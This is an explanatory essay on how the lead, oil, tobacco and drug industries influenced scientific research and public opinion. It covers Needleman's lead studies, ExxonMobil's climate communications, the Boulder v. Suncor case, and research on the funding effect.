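According to Patterson, visitors from Ethyl then offered him research money in the hope of favourable results. He refused. The Public Health Service did not renew its contract with him, the American Petroleum Institute ended its own, and some Caltech trustees tried unsuccessfully to have him fired. This account comes from a letter he wrote to Needleman in 1992, so it is better evidence that these things happened than that Ethyl caused them.

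The next year Kehoe and Patterson testified before Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee on air and water pollution. Kehoe said that the amount of lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the Second World War. Patterson replied that the National Air Sampling Network's figures for the same city showed a rise. Because there was now a second set of measurements, Kehoe could no longer settle the question by saying he had more experience than "anyone else alive".

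Expert committees were slower to change. When the National Academy of Sciences began a study of airborne lead in 1970, it left Patterson off the panel and made Kehoe a consultant. A DuPont scientist drafted two important sections of the report, which was published in 1972 and found no evidence of toxicity at low levels. The industry publicised it as evidence that airborne lead was safe. Patterson served on the academy's next lead committee, and its 1980 report included a chapter of his dissent.

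### Needleman's study of children's teeth

Needleman, a paediatrician with training in psychiatry, wanted to know whether lead harmed children who had no symptoms. Blood tests mainly show recent exposure, and sampling bone would have been painful, so he used baby teeth, which also store lead and fall out naturally. According to the public health blog The Pump Handle, his team recruited first- and second-grade pupils in Chelsea and Somerville, Massachusetts, between 1975 and 1978. Teachers collected the teeth and rated the children's behaviour in class.

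For *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979), Needleman and his colleagues collected teeth from more than 2,100 children. They compared 58 children whose teeth had high lead levels (27 parts per million or more) with 100 whose levels were low (under 5.1). They reported that the high-lead children did significantly worse on an IQ test, on several measures of speech and hearing, and on a measure of attention. None of 39 other variables explained the differences. Among all the children whose teeth were analysed, problem behaviour in class also became more common as lead levels rose.

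Needleman and Gee put the IQ difference at about 5 points, which the industry dismissed as small. It might be hard to notice in one child, but a 5-point drop in the average would roughly double the share of children scoring below 70, from about 2.3% to 4.8%, and reduce the share scoring above 130 from 2.3% to about 1%. These figures assume that the average starts at 100 and that the standard deviation stays at 15, the values to which IQ tests are scaled.

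A study like this cannot rule out every other difference between the children, so it was important to see whether other researchers found the same thing. By 1990, teams in several countries had linked lead to lower ability or worse attention, many of them at lower exposures, though Rice notes that some studies found no effect. A follow-up of the pupils in Needleman's study found that those with high lead levels in their teeth were about five times as likely to have repeated a school year.

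### The complaint against Needleman

EPA's scientific advisers examined criticisms of the study in 1983 and asked for reanalyses, which confirmed the link between tooth lead and lower IQ. The criticisms came back in 1990, when the US government sued three companies over pollution at Midvale, Utah, and asked Needleman to take part. The companies' witnesses included two psychologists, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr. Ernhart had once reported a link between lead and lower IQ, but later judged any effect minimal. She had since received industry research money and testified for a lead trade association.

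The two women spent two days with Needleman's printouts before the case settled for $63 million. Needleman (1992) says in *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health* that a lawyer then sent their written criticisms to the federal office that handled scientific misconduct. The lawyer's firm had earlier represented Ethyl and DuPont. According to Education Week (1992), Ernhart mainly objected that Needleman had left about 100 children out of his final results and had not adequately accounted for other influences on intelligence.

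Scientists normally argue about such questions in journals, but treating them as possible misconduct put Needleman's career at stake. In 1991 a panel at his university, Pittsburgh, found no evidence of fraud but would not rule out misrepresentation. He asked for a public hearing and got one after nearly 400 scientists signed a petition and he filed a complaint in federal court. At the hearing in April 1992, he produced the computer code that had excluded children for reasons such as a head injury. The code showed that he had applied the same rules to every child, but it did not show when he had chosen those rules. Scarr agreed that she had no specific charge of misconduct to make. The hearing board unanimously cleared him that May.

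Sklaroff (1994) reported in *Health Column* that the federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI) accepted that verdict in 1994 but told Needleman to correct errors in his published papers. The *ORI Annual Report 1994* (1995) names nobody in its case summaries, but one closely matches his. In that case the researcher had described the study's procedures inaccurately and misplotted three points on a graph. The university's committee recommended opening the full data to any interested scholar. Needleman had shared his data with other scientists but refused to share them with the lead industry because he feared its analysts would distort them. His fear was understandable, but his refusal also made it easier for suspicion to persist. Ernhart and Scarr continued to see themselves as whistleblowers whose access to the data had ended too soon.

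The complaint therefore turned up some real mistakes, but it did not overturn a finding that other researchers had by then replicated many times. It still took up much of Needleman's time, and he recalls in Goodman's *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds* that he had "no original ideas" while the case was pending. The complaint also came too late to save leaded petrol, which had almost disappeared by then. The criticisms were more useful in court, and defence lawyers in several other lead cases received copies.

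### How lead left petrol

The first decisive setback for leaded petrol came from the catalytic converter, not from concern about lead's effects on children. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust pollutants, and GM announced that it would achieve them with converters, which clean exhaust by passing it over platinum. Lead ruins the platinum, so GM now needed unleaded petrol. It no longer made money from the lead additive, having sold its stake in Ethyl in 1962. Ethyl's managers regarded GM's decision as a betrayal.

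EPA's medical staff worried that someone might invent a catalytic converter that tolerated lead, so they pressed for a limit based on health as well. In December 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce lead in stages, aiming for an average of 0.5 grams per gallon within five years. The industry used the oil crisis at the time to argue against the reduction. A full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* likened removing lead to throwing away a million barrels of oil a day, while EPA put the figure at an estimated 30,000.

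Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing that nobody had been poisoned by lead in the air. They won at first, but in 1976 the full appeals court upheld the rule. The court said that regulation under the Clean Air Act should "precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm", and that EPA could consider lead from petrol together with lead from other sources. The industry could no longer rely on Kehoe's burden of proof. The ruling came three years before Needleman's study, when the evidence of harm at low doses was still disputed.

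Americans' blood lead levels then fell as less lead was used in petrol. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount used in petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37%. The average for children dropped from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. Food companies also stopped using lead solder in cans during this period, so petrol does not account for the whole decline. But the figures for 1976 to 1980 were hard to reconcile with Kehoe's claim that people had always absorbed lead and that petrol made little difference.

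The Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits in 1982 but tightened them instead. In 1985 EPA ordered refiners to cut lead from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.1 by the start of 1986. Its economists estimated that this would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits of about $1.9 billion, in 1983 dollars. Nearly half of those benefits came from cheaper car maintenance, because lead corroded engines and exhausts. Another $600 million came from lower spending on medical care and remedial schooling for children. A newer and less certain estimate of the effect on adults' blood pressure raised the total to $7.8 billion. The estimated benefits exceeded the cost even without the blood pressure estimate and the savings on children.

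Congress later banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from January 1996. Sales lasted longer abroad, and the British manufacturer Octel bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep sales going there. Algeria, the last country selling leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

Concern about health was enough to greatly reduce the lead in German petrol. On scientific advice, Germany cut the limit to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976, years before its cars needed catalytic converters. But it introduced unleaded petrol only in 1984, when it wanted converters to protect its dying forests. Health evidence might eventually have eliminated lead on its own, but both countries took the final step when they adopted converters, which could not work with lead.

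### Why paint took longer

In 1892 an Australian doctor linked lead paint to poisoning in ten children who had chewed its flakes or swallowed its dust. Many European countries and Australia restricted lead paint between 1909 and the 1930s, mostly to protect painters. American companies kept promoting it to families. National Lead, which made the Dutch Boy brand, gave children colouring books in which a cheerful boy painter advertised its products. When the neurologist Randolph Byers suggested in 1943 that undiagnosed lead poisoning might explain some children's trouble at school, the Lead Industries Association threatened him with a million-dollar lawsuit, according to Needleman. The United States restricted lead paint indoors in 1971 and banned it for household use in 1978.

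A ban on leaded petrol cuts exposure almost at once, though lead remains in the soil, whereas a ban on lead paint leaves the old paint on the walls. The manufacturers had strong reasons to avoid paying for its removal. Individual families rarely won in court because they could seldom prove which company had made paint applied decades earlier.

Governments tried a different claim, public nuisance, which treats the paint as a hazard to the whole community and does not require proof of which company made the paint on each wall. Rhode Island won a jury verdict in 2006, but the state's supreme court overturned it in 2008. In California, a group of cities and counties argued in a case begun in 2000 that the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. A judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries (formerly National Lead) and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion.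 An appeals court upheld the finding of liability in 2017 but limited it to houses built before 1951, and the trial court then cut the sum to $409 million. The companies settled for $305 million in July 2019.

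## What did the fossil-fuel companies do, and has anything stopped them?

Parts of the oil companies' campaign have ended. Their main lobby group against climate action closed in 2002, and ExxonMobil gradually stopped publicly disputing that people were warming the planet. But no invention has made oil unusable, as the catalytic converter did with leaded petrol, and the companies have never signed a settlement like the tobacco companies'. The United States still has no lasting federal limit on greenhouse gases, and the Supreme Court is deciding whether local governments may sue the companies over climate damage.

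### What the companies' scientists expected

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's main trade association, received early warnings about climate change. In 1965 its president, Frank Ikard, told members about a White House science report warning that carbon dioxide from fuel might cause marked changes in climate by 2000. Three years later the Stanford Research Institute, in a report API had commissioned, called significant temperature changes by 2000 "almost certain". In 1980 the engineer John Laurmann told an API task force that warming might be barely noticeable in 2005 and catastrophic by the 2060s. These warnings came from outsiders, and Laurmann stressed the uncertainty. API certainly received them, but it is harder to establish what its members made of them.

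Exxon did its own research from the late 1970s, and journalists published some of its memos in 2015. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every temperature projection they could find in the company's internal documents and scientific papers. They found 16, dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, mostly with university colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

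The simplest test compared each projected rate of warming with the rate later observed. Ten of the 16 projections matched, within the statistical uncertainty. But a good model can give the wrong temperature if its users guess future emissions wrongly, so a second test compared the warming per unit of extra heat trapped, and 12 matched. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same projection. When the researchers counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 matched on the first test and 9 of 12 on the second. The paper's often-quoted accuracy range of 63% to 83% comes from these four counts. The projected warming averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, about the same as in independent models of the period.

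A projection with wide error bars is more likely to count as a match, so the researchers also calculated a skill score:

skill = 1 − (the model's error ÷ the error of a forecast of no warming)

A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that is no better than assuming no change scores zero. Exxon's models averaged 72% on the simpler measure, and one from 1985 scored 99%. The projections that NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

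Nobody in 1982 could have known which projections would prove right. The scores show that Exxon's scientists were about as well informed as those in universities and government, not that the company knew what would happen. The scientists were also candid with their managers about the uncertainty. In a 1982 briefing, they estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.3°C to 3.1°C, but added that nobody was likely to detect any warming before 1995.

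### What Exxon and Mobil told newspaper readers

ExxonMobil responded to the 2015 news reports by pointing to more than 50 peer-reviewed papers by its scientists and challenging critics to read the documents for themselves. Supran and Oreskes (2017) did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, comparing the company's papers and internal documents with its "advertorials", paid advertisements laid out like opinion articles, in the *New York Times*. Their sample of 187 documents covered Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, the company formed when the two merged in 1999.

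Supran and Oreskes recorded whether each document acknowledged or doubted that warming was real, that people caused it, and that its effects would be serious. They also recorded whether it suggested the problem was too hard or too costly to solve. One of them coded every document. Both then separately coded a random sample of 36, and they agreed on the overall position on human-caused warming in 89% of cases.

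They also treated doubt that the planet was warming as reasonable in documents published up to 1990, and doubt that people were responsible as reasonable in documents up to 1995. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, first reached those two conclusions in those years. The percentages below cover only documents that took a position on whether warming was real and human-caused.

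| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the 26 advertorials with a position, 21 (81%) expressed only doubt. Nine of those ran in 1997, when governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on emissions. Mobil told readers that year, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". Two years earlier, Exxon's principal climate scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, had contributed to the IPCC chapter that found a "discernible human influence" on the climate. In 2000, ExxonMobil illustrated an advertorial called "Unsettled Science" with a temperature record from the Sargasso Sea. Lloyd Keigwin, who produced the data, called this "very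 misleading", because one part of the Atlantic cannot represent the planet.

The evidence was weaker on how serious warming would be. Most advertorials that took a position doubted that it would be serious, but only ten of the peer-reviewed papers discussed the effects of warming, and the overall difference between the four types of document was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The 80% figure for internal documents also depends heavily on the allowance for early doubt. Without it, 17% of those documents simply acknowledged human-caused warming, while 61% both acknowledged and doubted it.

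Supran and Oreskes accepted the company's claim that its papers and internal documents had reflected the climate science of the time. They charged that the advertisements told readers about the scientists' doubts and left out the rest of what they were saying. They did not examine whether the company had suppressed any research. Nearly all the internal documents date from before the IPCC's 1990 report, so they contain little evidence of what executives told each other while the advertorials were running. Company scientists kept publishing papers that contradicted the advertisements through the late 1990s and early 2000s, which partly fills that gap.

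### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil's first complaint was that a few sentences in two advertorials undercut the analysis. Oreskes and Supran (2017), in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, replied that both advertorials were already in their sample.

In March 2018 ExxonMobil filed a longer critique in a Texas court, written by Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University. According to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, she objected that the researchers had coded the documents themselves, when coders should ideally not know what a study is trying to find. Oreskes had already written on Twitter in 2015 that "of course" Exxon had misled the public. Neuendorf also criticised how the researchers had chosen documents, and said that content analysis cannot show how a statement affects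 the public.

Supran and Oreskes pointed out in their 2020 *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* that ExxonMobil had paid for Neuendorf's critique and that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. That is a reason to read the critique carefully, but it doesn't answer the point about coders, because two people who share a view can agree with each other and still be biased in the same direction. Outsiders could settle this by recoding the documents. Neuendorf was also right about effects, since the researchers never measured what readers believed. The researchers had interests of their own too. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which had publicly condemned ExxonMobil, helped pay for the 2017 study, and two of the 2023 paper's three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies.

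ExxonMobil's better argument was about the merger of Exxon and Mobil. Swarup (2020), in *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, objected on the company's behalf that the study had compared Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's research. An industry-backed research group counted 25 of the 36 advertorials as older than the merger, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Swarup also complained that Greenpeace had "cherry-picked" the advertorials, according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*. Inside Climate News had published the original memos, so it was not a neutral party.

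Supran and Oreskes responded with a much larger search. For *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020), they and eight assistants screened 1,448 advertisements, most of which had nothing to do with climate. Among those from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on human-caused warming, 28 of 39 (72%) expressed doubt, which is lower than the original 81% but still a large majority. They also found that Mobil had received warnings of its own. In a 1983 status report, its staff discussed warming of 1.7°C to 3.3°C if carbon dioxide doubled, and noted that public alarm might lead to "restrictions on fossil fuel and land use". After the merger, ExxonMobil published advertorials expressing doubt under its own name. The merger complicates the original comparison between papers and advertorials, but it doesn't excuse either company.

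### The coalition, the 1998 plan and the think tanks

Readers could see who had paid for an advertorial and discount it. Oil companies also worked through groups, as John Hill had advised the tobacco companies to do. In 1989, oil, coal, car and electricity companies and their trade bodies formed the Global Climate Coalition, openly a business lobby, to oppose binding limits on emissions. In 1995 the coalition's own experts, with Mobil's involvement, wrote in a draft primer that the theories of "contrarians" who rejected the standard account of global warming offered no convincing argument. The coalition left that passage out of the version it distributed.

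In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that spared developing countries from limits or seriously harmed the American economy. The government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. In notes for a meeting with the coalition that year, a State Department official credited its members with influencing Bush. That may have been flattery, and the treaty had little chance of ratification anyway after the unanimous Senate vote. By 2001 the coalition was already losing members, including BP, Shell and Ford. It closed in 2002, saying it had served its purpose.

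In April 1998, a team brought together by API wrote the plan that best explains the strategy. The team included people from Exxon, Chevron and the electricity company Southern, as well as Steven Milloy of The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, the front group that APCO had launched for Philip Morris. The team didn't need to prove that the planet was not warming, because it wrote that it would achieve victory when average citizens and the media recognised uncertainties in climate science, and when people promoting Kyoto on the existing evidence appeared "out of touch with reality".

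The draft budget set aside $600,000 for work with the media, excluding paid advertising, and $300,000 for outreach. Another $5 million, over at least two years, would pay for a centre supplying scientific material to journalists, politicians and others. The team also wanted to recruit and train five independent scientists who were not already prominent in the debate. Companies with billions in revenue could easily afford this, but credible scientists with no history in the debate were harder to find. Someone leaked the plan to the *New York Times*, which reported it the same month, and industry representatives called it tentative. The plan is good evidence of what the team wanted, but it doesn't show that anyone carried it out as written.

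Oil companies could also make their arguments through think tanks, whose names readers didn't associate with oil. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, calculated in 2007 that ExxonMobil had given nearly $16 million to 43 such organisations between 1998 and 2005. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, asked the company in 2006 to stop funding groups that misrepresented climate science. In 2008 ExxonMobil announced that it would stop funding several of them.

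By then the groups had plenty of other funding. The sociologist Robert Brulle estimated in 2014 that 91 organisations opposing climate action had a combined income of about $900 million a year, although they spent much of it on other causes. Most of the money he could trace came from conservative foundations, and a growing share came through funds that conceal their donors. An oil company could therefore withdraw without closing the network it had helped to build. More recently, allies of the gas industry have used AI-written comments in fights over clean-air rules.

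### From doubt to delay

ExxonMobil stopped expressing public doubt only gradually. In 2005 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, still suggested sunspots as a possible cause of warming, and in 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, still spoke of uncertainty about the main drivers. But its advertorials had changed. From 2005 onwards, 15 of those that Supran and Oreskes coded acknowledged human-caused warming, 14 of them only by implication, discussing efficient engines or cleaner fuels without stating that fossil fuels were warming the planet. Thirteen of the 15 used the word "risk".

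Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, used software to compare the wording of 180 company documents and found that the public ones overemphasised "risk" and consumers' "demand" for energy. Because a risk may never happen, the word let the company sound responsible without conceding that the harm had begun. Demand is real, but stressing it shifts responsibility to consumers, much as cigarette makers did when they told juries that smokers had chosen to smoke.

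Arguments for delay are also harder to refute than arguments against the science. By the 2000s a reader could check whether scientists thought people were warming the planet, but honest people disagree about whether a carbon tax costs too much or whether a country should wait for China to act, because the answers depend on forecasts and values.

### Why no ban or settlement followed

Smokers can quit and refineries can take lead out of petrol, but in the 1990s nobody could replace fossil fuels at a comparable price. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, although solar panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s and car batteries became cheap at around the same time. General Motors had needed lead removed from petrol, but for most of the fossil-fuel companies' campaign, no industry of similar size stood to gain from cutting carbon dioxide.

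The damage is also spread across the whole world and many decades. Epidemiologists could tell a heavy smoker with lung cancer that cigarettes were by far the most likely cause. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming raised the chance or severity of a wildfire, but the carbon dioxide came from millions of sources. The geographer Richard Heede calculated in 2014 that ExxonMobil and the companies that formed it accounted for about 3% of industrial greenhouse-gas emissions since the 1750s, including emissions from the fuel their customers burned. That share is enormous for one company, but it makes the company only a small part of the cause of any particular fire.

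Climate change also became a party issue in the United States, which smoking and lead never quite did. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, campaigned for a limit on emissions with tradable permits. Eight House Republicans voted for such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never passed it. In 2022 no Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidised clean energy. The companies' campaign probably contributed to this split, but the parties were also moving apart on many subjects that oil companies had no stake in. Once doubting climate change became a sign of party loyalty, politicians and commentators had their own reasons to keep expressing doubt, whether or not anyone paid them.

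Federal policy has swung with each change of government. Congress cut back many of the 2022 subsidies in 2025, and the courts are now reviewing EPA's decision to rescind its endangerment finding. If they decide EPA lacks the power to regulate greenhouse gases, a future president could not simply restore the rules.

### The lawsuits and Suncor v. Boulder

As federal rules are rolled back, lawsuits are the main remaining way to hold the companies accountable for what they told the public. New York's attorney general accused ExxonMobil of misleading investors about the future cost of climate rules, and lost at trial in 2019. Most of the other plaintiffs are states and local governments seeking money for damage from floods, heat and fire. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the oil company Suncor in 2018. *Climate change lawsuit to kick off Supreme Court's next term*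 (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the federal government, which supports the companies, counts 60 states and localities with nearly identical suits.

Boulder's case has not reached trial. Colorado's supreme court allowed it to proceed, and the companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard arguments on 5 October 2026. The main question is whether federal law bars state-law claims for injuries caused by greenhouse gases emitted across state and national borders. The justices added the question of whether they have jurisdiction this early in the case.

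Kannon Shanmugam, the companies' lawyer, argued that the structure of the Constitution prevents one state from applying its law to a global problem, and that the Clean Air Act also bars the suits. Drugmand (2026) reports in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that Justice Elena Kagan asked what text and precedent supported the constitutional claim. Kagan also compared the case with those against tobacco and opioid companies, and asked whether federal law should have blocked them too. Shanmugam replied that those suits involved more specific harms and no air or water pollution. Chief Justice John Roberts said people can usually sue over harm that crosses a state line, as when someone throws a rock over it.

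In 2011 the Supreme Court stopped states from suing power companies over emissions under judge-made federal law, because Congress had given EPA the job of regulating emissions. EPA has since disclaimed that job, and Justice Neil Gorsuch asked the government's lawyer whether this change of position meant that "nobody can sue at all."

Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, insisted that the case was about deception, not emissions. But the alleged deception harmed Boulder only by leading people to burn more fuel, so the county must rely on emissions to connect the deception to the wildfire. Kagan suggested as much, though she seemed sympathetic to the suit. Justice Brett Kavanaugh said that earlier rulings "make crystal clear" that pollution crossing state lines is a federal matter, and Roberts worried that a win for Boulder would bring the same complaint from every state.

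Reporters' impressions differed. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) reported that a majority seemed sceptical of Boulder, while ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) described a court searching for consensus. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, thought the outcome was open. A law professor told Drugmand that the companies' broadest theory "had a bad day". These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a justice could reject the constitutional theory and still rule for the companies under the Clean Air Act.

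Justice Samuel Alito, who owns shares in the oil company ConocoPhillips, did not take part, so the remaining eight justices could tie.

| Possible result | What would happen next |
|---|---|
| Federal law bars the claims | Boulder's suit ends, and similar claims for damages probably end too |
| State-law claims may proceed | Boulder and the others continue in state courts |
| The Supreme Court lacks jurisdiction | Boulder continues in Colorado, and the question could return later |
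| A 4–4 tie | The Colorado ruling stands, with no national precedent |

Roll Call expects a decision by June 2027. A victory for Boulder would only let the county try to prove its case, but it could also lead to discovery and to files from the years when the advertorials were running. A loss would close off much of that route, which also matters for exposing AI-run campaigns. Whatever the justices decide, legislation could still protect the companies. Republicans in Congress introduced bills in September 2026 to shield them from climate lawsuits, according to Inside Climate News, which also published Kusnetz (2026), *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*.

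## Which tactics recur, and what did each one require?

The tobacco, lead and oil companies faced different scientific questions but answered their critics in much the same way. Researchers have since classified the tactics of a wider range of industries, which makes it possible to ask what a company needed to use each one.

### Two classifications

White and Bero (2010) worked mostly from documents that lawsuits had brought to light. They compared five industries: tobacco, drugs, lead, vinyl chloride (a gas used to make plastic), and the mines, foundries and other workplaces whose dust causes the lung disease silicosis. Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, list the six strategies they found:

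- manipulating the research question to get a predetermined answer
- funding and publishing helpful research
- suppressing unfavourable research
- distorting public discussion of the research
- changing scientific standards to suit the company
- taking favourable results straight to officials and the public, bypassing the usual scientific channels

Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed 68 texts on corporate influence over science in eight sectors: alcohol, chemicals and manufacturing, extractive industries, food and drink, fossil fuels, gambling, drugs and medical technology, and tobacco. Legg coded the texts line by line, starting from White and Bero's headings and adding new ones when a tactic did not fit. Gilmore recoded a fifth of the texts as a check. They identified 64 tactics, which they grouped into 19 strategies and then into five aims. The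 companies' aims were to skew what scientists study and publish, undermine unwelcome findings, spread their own message through many voices, change the rules by which officials use science, and build trust in the industry while hiding its role where that helped.

Each sector pursued at least four of the five aims. Gambling used the fewest strategies, 10 of the 19, and tobacco used all 19.

Both classifications include funding, suppression, attacks on research, new standards of proof and direct appeals to officials. Legg and colleagues started with White and Bero's headings, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two classifications were independent. They mainly added the rules of policymaking, such as requirements to assess the cost to business, and the concealment that makes other tactics work.

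Gaber and colleagues put the six strategies to a harder test on a new industry. They read 39 internal documents from DuPont and 3M on PFAS, the long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans and stain-proof fabric. The companies had suppressed research and distorted public discussion, and by 1970 they knew of toxic effects that public health researchers established about 40 years later. But Gaber and colleagues found no sign that the companies had funded favourable research or sent it to chosen audiences. The documents all came from one lawyer's litigation, so more may still turn up. Still, this evidence suggests that a company can hide a hazard for decades using only some of the six strategies.

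### How large is the funding effect?

The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored studies to reach conclusions that favour the sponsor more often than independent studies do. Barnes and Bero (1998) measured it in 106 review articles on secondhand smoke published between 1980 and 1995. Reviews matter because officials and doctors often read them instead of the original studies. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that 39 of the reviews concluded that secondhand smoke was not harmful. Authors with tobacco ties wrote 31 of the 106 reviews, and 29 of those (94%) reached that conclusion, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

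The odds of calling secondhand smoke harmless were therefore 29 to 2 for authors with tobacco ties and 10 to 65 for the rest, an odds ratio of about 94. After adjusting for each review's quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero put the odds ratio at 88.4, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.4 to 476.5. The interval is wide because only two reviews by authors with tobacco ties found harm. Bero describes the result as "about 90 times more likely", but when an outcome is common, an odds ratio is much larger than the ratio of probabilities. Measured by probability, authors with tobacco ties were about seven times as likely to call secondhand smoke harmless.

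These figures do not prove that money changed anyone's mind, because the companies looked for scientists who already doubted the evidence, as they did when they chose Clarence Cook Little. Either way, a large share of the reviews available to readers came from people the industry had picked or paid.

The effect in medicine is smaller. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. A risk ratio above 1 in the table means the outcome was more common in sponsored studies.

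| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favoured the product | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 |
| Study had satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05–1.50) | 13 |
| Conclusions agreed with results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent trials favoured a drug, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms. Sponsored trials did as well as others on the usual checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment), so an editor who relied on those checks would miss the problem.

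Research without industry funding can also lean in one direction. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, assumes that it doesn't when concluding that industry funding biases trials. But *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal tests of these cholesterol-lowering drugs and found larger benefits in the studies without company money. University scientists like striking results, and a company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to want an accurate answer. Even so, 18 of the 19 sponsored studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the other 28, although that difference could be due to chance.

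### How honest studies can mislead

A sponsor can bias a body of research without falsifying anything, starting with its choice of which questions to fund, as the tobacco companies did when they funded research on heredity. Legg and colleagues give the example of alcohol companies funding research on alcohol education, which keeps attention on teaching drinkers and away from taxes or limits on sales.

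The sponsor of a drug trial can also choose what to compare the drug with. A new drug looks more effective if the rival drug is given at a low dose, and seems to cause fewer side effects if the rival is given at a high dose. A short trial can end before slow-developing side effects appear. Sismondo says that Merck used most of the available design choices in one or another of its published trials of the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) to make the results more favorable.

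Sponsors have even more freedom in economic studies, because the results depend on assumptions about prices and future illness. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* found that every company-sponsored study favoured the sponsor's own statin, even over competing statins. Rival drugs cannot all be the best value for the same patients at the same prices, so the studies must have differed in their patients, prices or assumptions. Sponsors have similar freedom when they reanalyse existing data. After one study linked the metal beryllium to lung cancer, industry-funded consultants changed some parameters in the analysis, and the link was no longer statistically significant.

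Then the sponsor decides what to publish. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970, and according to Bero, the company's executives chose which of its findings to release. They released a study suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea, but not studies suggesting that the smoke drifting from a cigarette's tip was more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales.

A company can even mislead people with studies it had nothing to do with. Zócalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion* calls this "selective sharing". Suppose a product is harmful and each honest study has an 80% chance of detecting the harm (an invented figure). About 20 out of 100 studies will miss it. A company that sends doctors only those 20 can mislead them without lying about any study. In the 1950s, the tobacco companies' research committee sent pamphlets of selectively chosen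 research to hundreds of thousands of journalists, doctors and policymakers, according to Zócalo Public Square.

A sponsor can also produce its own misses. If it runs *n* studies, each with a chance *p* of detecting the harm, the chance that at least one will miss it is

1 − *p*ⁿ

If each study has an 80% chance (*p*) of detecting an effect, a sponsor who funds ten studies has an 89% chance that at least one will miss it. Smaller studies are cheaper and more likely to miss the effect. With *p* at 50%, four of them give the sponsor a 94% chance of at least one miss. The sponsor is then limited by the price of each study and the number of competent people willing to run it.

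### What each tactic needed

Many of these tactics are expensive, which Bero gives as one reason corporations dominate the known examples. But the large companies seldom ran out of money. They had more trouble finding people others would believe. Philip Morris judged research grants partly by whether the work would enhance the company's credibility. In Europe, British American Tobacco worked through a think tank and recruited companies from other industries because it knew a campaign linked to tobacco was unlikely to succeed.

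Ghostwriting means writing a paper for someone else to sign. Drug companies can easily hire writers, but they need a respected academic as the named author. Sismondo reports that 70% to 75% of the industry's spending on clinical trials goes to contract research firms, and argues that most manuscripts from sponsored trials probably begin with hired writers. *What did the scientific literature learn from internal company documents* reviewed 37 articles based on drug companies' files and found that 19 described ghostwriting or publication planning.

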